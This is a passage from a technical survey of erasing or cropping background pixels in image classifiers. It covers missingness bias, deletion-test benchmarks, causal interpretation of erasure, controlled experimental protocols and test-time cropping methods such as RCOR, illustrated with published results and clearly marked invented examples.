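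Generated fills can work better than plain colours. In Lindl and colleagues' test on one photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME ranked the plaster as the most important region with LaMa as the fill, but not with any of eight plain colours. They also compared altered images with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a CNN's features. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for each region's mean colour and 56.5 for DeepFill, an older inpainting model. Generated content can thus be less realistic than a plain colour. A low distance also does not prove that a fill erased the original, because a fill that perfectly redrew it would score very well.

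A generated fill can also introduce a new object. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) inpaints towards the classifier's second-choice class. It erases no more than half the image, because beyond that the inpainting model often just adds another object of that class. If an image of a ship were misclassified and "ship" were the second choice, this method could make the prediction correct by painting in a second ship.

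*IBO* (2024) avoids this problem in tissue images by filling gaps with realistic non-cancerous tissue, so the fill carries no evidence of cancer. Ordinary photographs have no such obvious neutral fill, so someone classifying ships and planes would have to look for a background that favours neither.

A diffusion model was the best of five fills by Blücher and colleagues' measure, which gives higher scores to fills that preserve the classifier's original answer. This is reasonable when that answer is right, but if the classifier has labelled a ship "plane", a fill may preserve the error by restoring the sky.

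### Models that can ignore missing patches

A vision transformer can avoid fills altogether. Its self-attention layers accept any number of patches, so a program can drop some patches before the first layer. The numbers representing each remaining patch still encode its position in the image.

Jain and colleagues dropped image patches from the input to ViT-S, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and often didn't change even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. Blacking out patches biased ViT-S more than dropping them did, but less than blacking them out biased ResNet-50.

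Dropping works only on whole patches. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that touched the region to be erased. Erasing the sky around a ship this way would also remove part of the ship's edge. To preserve the whole ship, a user has to keep every patch that touches it and accept some leftover sky. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 pixels reduces the leftover sky, since each patch then covers only about 2.3 by 2.3 of the original pixels.

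Owners of a CNN can instead retrain it on images with missing patches. After Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its predictions changed much less often when patches were missing. The transformer behaved almost the same with or without this training. Whether training with masks also improves accuracy on ordinary images is a separate question.

Hiding patches from a transformer with attention masks does not always reduce bias as much as filling them with the mean colour. On one collection of medical images, Sridhar and colleagues measured a bias B of 0.150 with attention masks, 0.097 with the mean colour and 0.170 with black patches. Fine-tuning on masked images brought B to 0.027 or lower on all three of their image collections.

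Sridhar and colleagues also proposed a correction called MCal, which takes less computation because it leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its class scores. If z is the list of scores for an erased image, MCal replaces it with Wz + b. It fits the matrix W and the list b so that the adjusted prediction matches the network's prediction for the intact image. In the collection where B was 0.170, MCal reduced B to 0.009. MCal has only 110 numbers to fit with ten classes but about a million with 1,000 classes, so they suggest a simpler version for large label sets.

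MCal is fitted to reproduce the original prediction, whether right or wrong. This is a problem when the aim is to correct errors, because fitting it on ships misclassified as planes would train it to restore the mistake. Fitting it only on correctly classified images would avoid this.

### Deletion tests and retraining

Missingness bias also affects the tests researchers use to choose a saliency map. In the deletion test that Petsiuk and colleagues used, for example, a steep drop in the predicted class's probability may come from the fill instead of the lost pixels.

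Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate the two:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and compare the results with random erasure.

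A network retrained on the erased images has learned that the fill carries no information, so a drop in its accuracy is better evidence that the erased pixels mattered. With a random 90% of pixels erased, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 0.5% of the time and a retrained one 63.5%, so most of the ordinary network's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar fill. In this test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random selection at finding the pixels that mattered. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of the image did much better.

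An ordinary deletion test measures whether a particular network relies on certain pixels. Because ROAR involves retraining, it instead measures whether a new network can learn the classes without them. A network trained on ships without sky would probably learn to recognise hulls, but that would not establish that the sky had misled the first network. Redundant pixels also make the result harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 and found that, for several maps including integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did better.

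A retrained network can also learn the class from the shape of the mask. Rong and colleagues therefore developed remove-and-debias (ROAD), which uses their interpolated fill and skips retraining. With a fixed fill, deleting the most salient pixels first and deleting the least salient first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods. With interpolation, the correlation between the two rankings rose to about 0.6. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

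Hesse and colleagues instead fine-tune one network on a set of images, half of which are missing a single random patch. Because the patch's position is random, it gives no information about the class, and the same network can be used to test every saliency method. With the most damaging patch missing from each image, ResNet-50's accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% after. Its accuracy on intact images hardly changed. This method suits the erasure problem well because it alters the network only slightly and takes about seven hours of computing. However, the fine-tuned network may rely on somewhat different pixels, so the user should confirm that it still makes the original error.

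The choice of fill can change which saliency map ranks best. Blücher and colleagues ran deletion tests with 40 combinations of fill, region size and model, and got 17 different rankings when they deleted the most salient regions first and 23 when they deleted the least salient first. They reduced the number to 7 by subtracting the area under the most-salient-first curve from the area under the least-salient-first curve. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) rejects deletion tests as a meaningful measure for its medical images, partly because it is unclear which fills are neutral.

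### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions collapse into a few odd classes, or into one ordinary class on a small label set | Missingness bias | Measure B with random erasure. Drop patches in a vision transformer, or fine-tune a CNN on masked images. If neither is possible, erase fewer and larger regions or try MCal. |
| The result changes with the fill colour | The network treats the fill as evidence | Check whether 0 means black or the mean colour. Repeat with at least three fills, and count only corrections that appear with all of them. |
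| Random erasure does as well as salient erasure | The fill or the amount erased outweighs the choice of pixels, or the map is uninformative | Erase less and change the fill. If the two still do equally well on a network fine-tuned with masks, try another saliency map. |
| The label stays wrong after a large erasure | The fill has restored the evidence, similar evidence remains elsewhere, or the background is not the cause | Inspect the filled image. Replace blur or generated content with the mean colour, and erase the whole connected region. |
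| The label becomes correct only when the mask follows the object exactly | The mask's edge reveals the object's shape | Leave an irregular margin around the object and repeat. |

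## Testing whether the erased pixels caused the error

Suppose a network labels a ship "plane", and a user blacks out the most salient parts of the sky. If the network then answers "ship", it is tempting to conclude that the sky caused the error. Bennett and Min drew this conclusion from their two ship images. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The saliency map marks the pixels on which the wrong answer depends.
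2. Erasing those pixels removes the information in them and changes nothing else.
3. After the erasure, the network gives the correct label.
4. Therefore, those pixels caused the error.

The user observes only the corrected label and has to assume that erasing the pixels only removed information. If it did, the corrected label would show that the error depended on the erased pixels, however the user chose them. The saliency map matters for the further claim that these pixels, and not others, were responsible.

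### What an intervention on pixels establishes

Bennett and Min described erasure as equivalent to "do(x)", a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where x happens to be true, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone makes x true. Photographs with a lot of sky may often receive the label "plane" simply because many of them show planes. To find out how the sky affects the label of one picture, someone has to change only the sky.

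A user can run the same network on the same picture with and without the sky, so any difference in the output must come from the changed pixels. Erasure is therefore an intervention, but it replaces the sky with black boxes, so missingness bias could also explain the new label.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) includes the fill in its definition of a cause. Each pixel either keeps its original value or takes a chosen fill value. A set of pixels is a cause of the label if replacing the whole set with the fill changes the label and replacing any smaller part of it does not. The same patch of sky can therefore be a cause when the fill is black but not when it is a blur. Bennett and Min did not check whether a smaller erasure would have worked, so we can say at most that their boxes contained a cause.

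Before interpreting any other result, a user should classify a blank image with each fill. Kelly and Chockler point out that a network may give a completely masked image the same label as the original, in which case no pixels are needed to produce that label. A completely masked image may also get the correct label for an image the network misclassified. If a network labels an entirely black picture "ship", blacking out enough of almost any part of a misclassified ship image will eventually "correct" the label.

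### How easily a wrong label becomes correct

When a user tests only misclassified images, a change of label can only correct an error or leave the image misclassified. Any disturbance will therefore appear to help, even if it would cause just as many errors on images the CNN classifies correctly.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how many errors a change of framing alone can correct. They resized each ImageNet photograph to 36 scales and cropped it around nine points, making 324 versions. ResNet-50 classified 75.75% of the photographs correctly with the standard crop, but 96.78% had at least one version that it classified correctly. Reframing could therefore correct about 87% of its errors, whereas 324 random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the correct one at most 32.4% of the time. Zooming in removes background, so some of these corrections may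 support Bennett and Min's idea. But zooming out, which shrinks the object along with its surroundings, was enough to correct at least two-fifths of the errors.

Labels can also be unstable without any deliberate search. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a swimming alligator whose label changed erratically from frame to frame, including to "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Kelly and Chockler saw similar instability when they revealed a photograph of a ladybug bit by bit. A small set of pixels was enough for ResNet-50 to output "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The label for the complete photograph was "ladybug" again. A label this unstable may become correct by accident at some stage of an erasure.

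A correction found by searching is even weaker evidence about the cause of an error. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, noticed that saliency maps often look much the same for correct and incorrect answers. For example, the map covers the whole bird whether the network correctly answers "Laysan albatross" or wrongly answers "frigatebird". To find the part responsible, they replace the features at the most influential position in the network's last feature map with similar ones from a correctly classified image, and repeat this up to 100 times until the label is correct. But they choose each replacement partly because it raises the score of the correct class, so the features they add may correct the label even if the ones they removed didn't cause the error.

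### Necessary for the error or sufficient for it

Erasing pixels tests only whether they are necessary for an error, meaning that the network no longer makes it without them. Testing whether they are sufficient requires masking everything else and checking whether the network still gives the wrong label. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call necessity and sufficiency the building blocks of all successful explanations.

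In the invented example of the ship and the sky, a single sky position is sufficient for the wrong label but far from necessary. If everything except one of the 43 sky positions is neutral, "plane" still wins by 4 points to 0. Yet the label changes only once 14 sky positions are erased. Any 14 will do, and there are about 78 billion ways to choose them, so it makes little sense to ask which 14 caused the error, even though the sky as a whole did.

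*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) searches real photographs for the smallest region whose replacement lowers a class score, and for the smallest region that supports the class when placed in a neutral image. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) explains that these two regions can differ because the rest of the image may also contain important features.

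Sufficient sets are limited in what they can reveal about errors. Carter and colleagues found that VGG16 classified CIFAR-10 images with 93.3% accuracy from the 5% of pixels most important to its classification, but with only 10.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, from a random 5%. This difference is good evidence that the selected pixels contain something the network uses, but it does not show that erasing them from the full picture would change the label.

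Studies have also produced conflicting results on whether errors depend on fewer pixels than correct answers do. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for misclassified images. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found larger ones in all 15 of the ImageNet classifiers they tested. With Inception V3, for example, the average set covered 27.1% of a misclassified image and 23.1% of a correctly classified one. The two studies used different images and networks. They also defined sufficiency differently: Carter and colleagues required the network to reach a fixed level of confidence from the pixels, whereas Kelly and colleagues required only that the label stay the same. Given these conflicting results, the size of a sufficient set is not a dependable sign of a background-driven error.

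If erasing the pixels does not correct the error, the background may still be the cause, since similar evidence may remain elsewhere in the image. The background can also cause errors through its effect on training. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) studies networks that outline an object and name it, and tests them with the background replaced by the mean colour. Even with the background replaced, networks trained with a stronger link between object and background could misname the object more often. The link had apparently affected how these networks interpreted the object itself, and changing the background of a test image cannot undo that.

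### Tracing an error through the network's filters

*Where do Models go Wrong?* is the most thorough test of the erasure argument. Levin and colleagues first look for the parts of the network that malfunctioned, then for the pixels that affected those parts.

With L for the loss on one image, they compute for each learned weight θ(i)

s(i) = |∂L/∂θ(i)|,

the rate at which the loss on this image would respond to a small change in the weight. They average these values over all the weights in a convolutional filter k to get a(k). Filters in early layers tend to have high values for every image, so the next step compares each filter with its usual behaviour:

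z(k) = (a(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k),

where μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of a(k) over the validation images. As an invented example, if a filter normally averages 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and a picture of a shark gives 0.035, then z is 3. The loss on this picture is unusually sensitive to that filter.

To get from filters to pixels, Levin and colleagues take the filters with the highest z, ten in their main example, and multiply those ten values by 100. Call the original list of values z and the exaggerated list z′. The saliency of pixel p is

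M(p) = |∂d(z, z′)/∂x(p)|,

where d is the cosine distance, which measures the difference in direction between two lists of numbers. A high M(p) means that changing the pixel slightly would strongly affect how much those ten filters stand out.

Before using salient filters to explain errors, Levin and colleagues tested whether switching them off corrected any. In ResNet-50, switching off about 30 of the most salient filters corrected 12% of the misclassified ImageNet validation images. Switching off up to 100 random filters never did better. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. The salient filters therefore had some connection with the errors, although switching them off left at least 88% uncorrected.

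### The shark and the killer whale

ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a great white shark "killer whale". The picture also contained a seal and a boat, and the saliency map highlighted both. To test whether the network had misclassified the seal as a killer whale, Levin and colleagues masked only the seal. The probability of "killer whale" fell and that of the shark rose, but the label was still wrong.

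Masking all of the most salient areas corrected the label, and extending the mask to less salient areas made the network more confident in the shark. Masking either a person or a patch of water with low salience instead made it more confident in "killer whale". These two controls make it less likely that just any mask would have corrected the label. Levin and colleagues suggest that the network associated the combination of a sea creature and a man-made structure with killer whales, which often appear in ImageNet near structures resembling the boat.

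Levin and colleagues also pasted the region, which shows a seal and a boat, into 40 other photographs of great white sharks that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them. This is stronger evidence than another erasure would have been, because it adds the suspected cause to new images instead of leaving a hole in the original. But the average increase was only 3.75%, so the region makes the error more likely without usually being enough to cause it. They report no comparison with another pasted object of the same size, which might also have raised the probability.

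### Masking across a whole dataset

For a broader test, Levin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of the ImageNet training set and collected images it misclassified from the other half, using those with a rectangle marked around the object. They masked the most salient regions outside the rectangle. On average, the probability of the correct class rose and that of the wrong class fell (p < 0.05 for both). Masking the same number of random pixels outside the rectangle had no significant effect on either probability (p = 0.854 for the correct class and p = 0.695 for the wrong one).

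This is the best evidence so far that saliency maps can find background pixels that contribute to errors, because it covers many images, leaves the object unmasked and includes a control. But it does not show how many errors the method corrects. If masking raised the probability of the correct class from 20% to 22% in each of thousands of images while the wrong class stayed above 50%, the change would be highly statistically significant, but no errors would be corrected.

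The control matched the number of masked pixels but not necessarily their arrangement, which matters because scattered random pixels remove less information than connected regions do. A significant result for one kind of mask and an insignificant result for the other also do not by themselves show that the masks' effects differ. To show that, Levin and colleagues would have needed to compare the two directly on the same images.

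The method also uses the true label from the start, because the loss depends on it. Like the map of D, it can therefore diagnose only known errors. Using the label also gives the salient mask an advantage over the random mask, which is chosen without it.

Some of the corrections had nothing to do with the background. When Levin and colleagues allowed the mask to cover the object, hiding a dog's ears helped the network identify the breed, and hiding a ray's spots helped it identify the kind of ray. In other images the official label was doubtful, and the "correction" replaced an answer that was arguably better. Anyone counting corrected labels should therefore remove mislabelled images first.

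### Cropping the background out of ImageNet-A

Li and colleagues tested the influence of the background by removing almost all of it. They first ran Grad-CAM on 100 random images from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. The network they examined, ResNeXt50, classified only 6% correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the map for the predicted label did not overlap the object, as judged by eye. For example, the network labeled a stingray a "volcano" with 88% confidence, and the map highlighted the surroundings.

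Ten volunteers then drew rectangles around the objects in the whole collection. Li and colleagues left out a few unsuitable images and cropped the rest to these rectangles. The table shows the accuracy (%) before and after cropping.

| Network | Whole image | Cropped to the object | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt50 | 4.81 | 29.42 | 24.61 |
| ResNeXt101 | 5.85 | 34.80 | 28.95 |
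| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 | 11.20 |

Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network receives the cropped picture at full input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave ResNet-50 smaller inputs, so that each object stayed at roughly its original scale. Accuracy in this test was 16.94%. They attribute these 16.94 points mainly to the reduced background and the remaining 8.23 to the larger objects. Scale mattered most for small objects. In one group of 868 images, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

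The figure of 16.94 points probably overstates the background's effect, because of how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each candidate image and discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. ResNet-50's accuracy on the remaining images is so low that any change in it is almost certain to be an increase. For example, Li and colleagues raised it from 0.00% to 3.91% by fine-tuning the network on larger inputs, with the whole background still in place.

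Taesiri and colleagues obtained a larger gain without locating any objects. They enlarged every ImageNet-A image and kept the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the centre, so the crop also removes background and is an imperfect control. But the result shows how much a crude change of framing can improve accuracy on this collection. The gains for EfficientNet-B7 are more informative because nobody used that network to select the images, although they still combine the effects of removing background and enlarging objects.

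The ResNeXt50 results also show that a saliency map reveals little about the effect of removing the background. About 70% of this network's sampled errors had maps that missed the object, but cropping corrected only about a quarter of its errors on balance, even with the help of enlargement. So in most cases where the map highlighted the background, removing the background did not correct the error.

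### A protocol with controls

A convincing test has to show that erasing the suspected pixels corrects more errors than other erasures of the same area. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) deleted regions from photographs, both by blurring them and by filling them with the mean colour, and measured the effect on a classifier of photographic composition. Masking the entire image lowered the class score more than masking the regions that people had marked as relevant. A larger mask can therefore seem to cover a more important cause simply because it removes more of the image.

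The following four erasures separate the main explanations.

| Region erased | What a high fix rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Most salient background | The located pixels may have caused the errors |
| Random background | The exact location matters little |
| Least salient background | Disturbing the background anywhere is enough, or the map is wrong |
| Part of the object | Any damage to the image can correct the label |

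For the test itself:

1. **Prepare the images.** Collect about 200 errors, remove mislabelled images and outline the labelled object in each of the rest. Choose the area and the fills on a separate set of images, so that the test images cannot influence the choice.
2. **Locate the pixels.** Map D, the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class, and erase the background region that raises it most.
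3. **Run the controls.** Move a mask of the same size and shape to a random part of the background, to the least salient part and onto the object. If the object is too small for the mask, use a smaller mask in all four cases. Draw one random position per image, because trying ten and counting any success would inflate the fix rate of the control.
4. **Repeat with at least three fills.** Report the fix rate for each, as well as the number of images that every fill corrects.
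5. **Paste the region elsewhere.** Copy the salient background into correctly classified images of the same class, without covering the object. Paste an equally large region of low salience into the same places for comparison. If the salient region causes the error, it should raise the wrong class more often and by more.
6. **Erase from correct images too.** Apply all four erasures to correctly classified images on which the network was about as uncertain as it was on the errors. If salient erasure makes as many of these wrong as it makes errors right, the network is probably reacting to the disturbance.

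The random control can be misleading when the background is uniform. In the invented picture of a ship, every part of the sky is equally misleading, so a random mask would work as well as a salient one even though the sky caused the error. Such a result is evidence against the map's choice of pixels, but not against the background as the cause. Erasing part of the object is a better control here because it disturbs the image without removing any sky.

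### Comparing two erasures on the same images

Suppose erasing salient pixels corrects 40 of 200 misclassified images, erasing random pixels corrects 25, and 15 images are corrected by both methods. The following table shows these invented results.

| | Random erasure corrects it | Random erasure does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient erasure corrects it | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Salient erasure does not | 10 | 150 | 160 |
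| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The 15 images that both erasures correct and the 150 that neither corrects say nothing about which erasure is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 35, of which salient erasure alone corrected 25 and random erasure alone corrected 10. If the two were equally good, each of these 35 images would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other. The test statistic is

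χ² = (25 − 10)² / (25 + 10) = 225 / 35 ≈ 6.4,

which gives p ≈ 0.01. An exact calculation, which is safer when the numbers are small, gives p ≈ 0.017. Salient erasure probably does work better than random erasure here.

Compared with the random-mask control, however, the map's choice of pixels accounts for a net gain of only 15 of the 40 corrections. The fix rates are 20% with the map and 12.5% with the random mask, a difference of 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 points. The background may have caused some of the other 25 errors, since the random mask also erased background, but an unstable label or the fill could explain those corrections instead. Comparing the results with those for on-object erasure and for other fills would help to tell these explanations apart.

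## Erasing at test time without spoiling correct predictions

When testing erasure on known errors, the tester already knows which images the classifier got wrong and what their correct labels are. For new images, the user has neither piece of information and usually does not know where the object is either. Any erasure will therefore also alter images that the classifier already labels correctly, which usually far outnumber its errors.

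### How much harm cancels the gain

Write E for the classifier's error rate, f for the fix rate among its errors and h for the harm rate among its correct answers. Then

change in accuracy = E × f − (1 − E) × h.

Erasure raises accuracy only if h is less than f × E / (1 − E).

Bennett and Min's VGG16 classified 9,357 images correctly and made about 643 errors. Suppose the background caused 10% of the errors and erasure corrected half of those. Erasure would then fix 5% of the errors, or 32 images, but spoiling more than 0.34% of the correct predictions would cancel that gain. The 10% and the half are assumptions, but 0.34% is a very low limit, given that one network on ImageNet-9 classified about 35% of the images correctly only with their own background.

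One way to raise the limit is to erase only when the classifier is unsure. Suppose the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence include 550 correctly classified ones and 22 of the 32 errors that erasure would fix. Erasing only in these images misses 10 of the corrections, but the harm rate can reach 22/550, or 4%, before the gain disappears. The table shows the net change in the number of correctly classified images.

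| Harm rate | Erasure on all 10,000 images | Erasure on the 1,000 least confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +23 | +21 |
| 0.34% | 0 | +20 |
| 2% | −155 | +11 |
| 4% | −342 | 0 |

The harm rate will probably be higher in the low-confidence group, because a small disturbance is more likely to change a label that scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. A confidence threshold also misses errors like the stingray that ResNeXt50 labelled "volcano" with 88% confidence.

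The formula also shows why the same method can raise accuracy on one set of images and lower it on another. With a fix rate of 20% and a harm rate of 5%, a classifier that is right 90% of the time loses 2.5 percentage points, while one that is right 30% of the time gains 12.5. Large gains on images chosen for their difficulty are therefore weak evidence of gains on ordinary images.

### Choosing between a crop and the whole image

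Janouskova and colleagues tested a more careful way of deciding when to remove the background. Their method, RCOR, crops the image to an object instead of painting over the surroundings, so it needs no fill. It then chooses between the crop's label and the whole image's label:

1. A detector called OWLv2 draws rectangles around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class, and gives each rectangle an "objectness" score w(k). RCOR keeps the rectangle with the highest score, w(1), and any others that score above 0.2.
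2. The classifier labels each crop. Its confidence p(k) is the probability it gives to its top class.
3. RCOR selects the crop with the highest value of w(k) × p(k).
4. The classifier also labels the whole image, with confidence p(F).
5. RCOR uses the selected crop's label if w(k) × p(k) > w(1) × p(F), and the whole image's label otherwise.

If the selected crop also has the highest objectness score, the two scores cancel and the more confident label is chosen. For a crop of a less prominent object, the label is chosen only if its confidence exceeds that of the whole image's label by a wider margin.

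Suppose a classifier labels a whole image of a ship "plane" with 74% confidence. The detector finds the ship with a score of 0.6 and a buoy with a score of 0.3. The classifier then labels the ship crop "ship" with 85% confidence and the buoy crop "plane" with 90%, so the products of score and confidence are 0.51 and 0.27. RCOR selects the ship crop and compares its 0.51 with the whole image's score, 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44. The crop scores higher, so the final label is "ship". If the sky had made the classifier 95% confident in "plane", the whole image would have scored 0.57 and the error would have remained.

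Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR with ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a CNN about the size of ResNet-50, and with SigLIP2, which was trained on images and text, as CLIP was. The table gives accuracy on whole images (%) and the change in percentage points when using only the selected crop or when RCOR combines the crop with the whole image. Hard ImageNet contains 15 classes strongly associated with their backgrounds, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints.

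| Images | ConvNeXt, whole | Crop only | Combination | SigLIP2, whole | Crop only | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35 | −0.12 | +1.03 | 82.12 | −4.97 | +0.29 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.33 | −4.93 | 0.00 | 74.40 | −17.07 | −1.33 |
| CounterAnimals, common surroundings | 87.26 | +1.89 | +2.70 | 91.95 | −0.99 | +0.63 |
| CounterAnimals, rare surroundings | 71.62 | +6.02 | +6.07 | 82.42 | +0.60 | +1.89 |
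| ImageNet-A | 10.36 | +19.63 | +15.28 | 60.93 | +3.70 | +4.94 |
| ObjectNet | 25.70 | +13.55 | +12.16 | 60.68 | −1.24 | +3.32 |

These are net changes, so they do not show how many images each method fixed and how many it harmed, but they do give a minimum for each. SigLIP2 lost 4.97 points on ImageNet, so cropping must have spoiled at least 6.1% of its correct predictions there. On Hard ImageNet, cropping must have spoiled at least 23% of SigLIP2's correct predictions. On ImageNet-A, it must have fixed at least 22% of ConvNeXt's errors.

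The combination avoided most of the damage but lost some of ConvNeXt's largest gains, because the classifier is sometimes more confident in a wrong answer from the whole image. It lost much more accuracy on Spawrious, a synthetic collection in which each dog breed has a typical background that changes in the test images. A ConvNeXt trained on whole images was right 37.91% of the time, one trained on crops 94.31%, and the two combined 82.95%.

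### How much of the gain comes from removing the background

Some of these gains come from cropping alone. ConvNeXt normally classifies only the central part of a photograph, but Janouskova and colleagues used the whole image as their baseline. Restoring the usual centre crop, with no detector, improved accuracy by 0.54 points on ImageNet, 3.41 on ImageNet-A and 11.83 on ObjectNet. Compared with the centre crop, the combination gained only 0.49 points on ImageNet and 0.33 on ObjectNet, but it gained 11.87 on ImageNet-A, where locating the object clearly helped.

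Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that combining two predictions can also improve accuracy even if neither removes a misleading background. On ImageNet, SigLIP2 did about as well when they replaced the single-object crop with one rectangle around all the detected objects (82.47% against 82.41%). On ImageNet-A, the single-object crop did better (65.87% against 63.97%). Isolating one object therefore seems to matter mainly when the rest of the scene is misleading.

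The classifier's confidence was not enough to choose between the two labels on ordinary photographs. When Janouskova and colleagues removed the objectness scores and took the most confident answer, ConvNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet was 82.35%, the same as without cropping. All of the 1.03-point gain depended on information from the detector. The low-confidence threshold in the earlier example also relies only on the classifier's confidence, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

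### When the detector misses and when the context matters

Janouskova and colleagues identify localization as the main limit on RCOR. To estimate what better localization would achieve, they gave the detector the correct class to look for. With ConvNeXt, the combination's accuracy rose from 83.38% to 84.69% on ImageNet and from 81.33% to 82.13% on Hard ImageNet. The higher accuracies are upper limits, because the correct class isn't known in advance for new images.

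However, the same experiment suggests that missing context is also a problem. When the detector was given the correct class, accuracy on crops alone on Hard ImageNet fell from 76.40% to 66.27%. The crops were presumably more likely to show the right object, but the network had been trained on whole images and could not always recognise the object without its surroundings. A ConvNeXt fine-tuned on crops improved from 72.27% to 80.93% with the same change.

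A stronger classifier gained less. EVA-02, a large vision transformer, classified 90.05% of ImageNet images correctly, and the combination lowered this to 89.29%. Even when the detector was given the correct class, accuracy rose only to 90.34%. EVA-02 makes fewer errors, so cropping has fewer predictions to correct and more that it could spoil. The combination still raised accuracy by 2.42 points on ImageNet-A and 4.10 points on ObjectNet.

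Discarding useful context lowered scores on fungi. On FungiTastic, a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on crops scored 44.96% averaged over species, compared with 47.57% for one trained on whole images. Janouskova and colleagues reached 48.17% by combining the two, after adjusting the rule to favour the whole image more strongly. BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for living things, fell from 18.58% to 13.64% on crops, although the paper's text gives a larger drop of 6.8 points. Imprecise crops and the missing habitat may both have contributed to these losses.

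If someone records a specimen's habitat, removing the background need not discard that information. In a separate experiment with a larger ConvNeXt, Janouskova and colleagues used the recorded habitat to adjust the class probabilities. Accuracy rose from 43.50% to 47.26% with whole images and from 44.00% to 48.22% with crops.

### Results that use the correct label

Researchers obtained some impressive results for cropping and masking by using the correct label to choose among several versions of an image. The table compares these results with the same models' results without the label. The Waterbirds and UrbanCars figures are worst-group accuracy, and the rest are ordinary accuracy (%).

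| Method | Model and images | Original image | Choice uses the label | No label used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooming | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.75 | 96.78 | 77.30 |
| Crop or whole image | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.35 | 84.69 | 83.38 |
| Crop or whole image | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.36 | 28.51 | 25.64 |
| Object masks | CLIP, ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| Object masks | CLIP, Waterbirds | 83.6 | 96.0 | 86.8 |
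| Object masks | CLIP, UrbanCars | 87.2 | 100.0 | 95.2 |

In their zooming experiments, Taesiri and colleagues reached 96.78% accuracy by counting an image as correct if any of its 324 reframed versions was classified correctly. Without using the correct label, they averaged the predictions from the zoomed-in versions, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.55 points, about 7% of the apparent possible gain. Averaging over the standard ten crops (five positions and their mirror images) raised it slightly more, to 77.43%.

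The best way to combine the versions varied with the model. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, averaging the zoomed-in versions raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3.56 points, more than the 2.12 points from ten crops. For CLIP, averaging them lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while ten crops raised it by 1.97. Taking only the most confident answer was worse than averaging. It lowered ImageNet accuracy for all six models tested, by 5.02 points for CLIP, though it raised accuracy for all six on ImageNet-A.

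Taesiri and colleagues also adapted MEMO, a method that briefly retrains the network on each test image to make its predictions more confident and consistent across 16 altered versions of that image. Using random zooms as the alterations raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 77.50% and took 0.64 seconds per image. MEMO's usual mixture of distortions gave 77.27% and took 1.24 seconds. Averaging predictions over ten crops gives a similar gain, and neither method needs to locate the object.

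The mask results in the table come from *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025). A segmentation program divides the image into objects and regions. For each one, the method replaces everything else with grey, crops the picture and classifies it. The main results use the mask that gives the correct class the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues present this as a way to test the masks, not as a method to deploy.

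For a version that works without the label, they classified each masked picture with five CLIP models and kept the mask that gave the most confident predictions, measured by lowest average entropy. On ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand images, masking lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, even though the random backgrounds it is meant to remove should hinder classification. The loss probably came from choosing the wrong mask, since the same set of masks raised accuracy to 95.2% when the label guided the choice.

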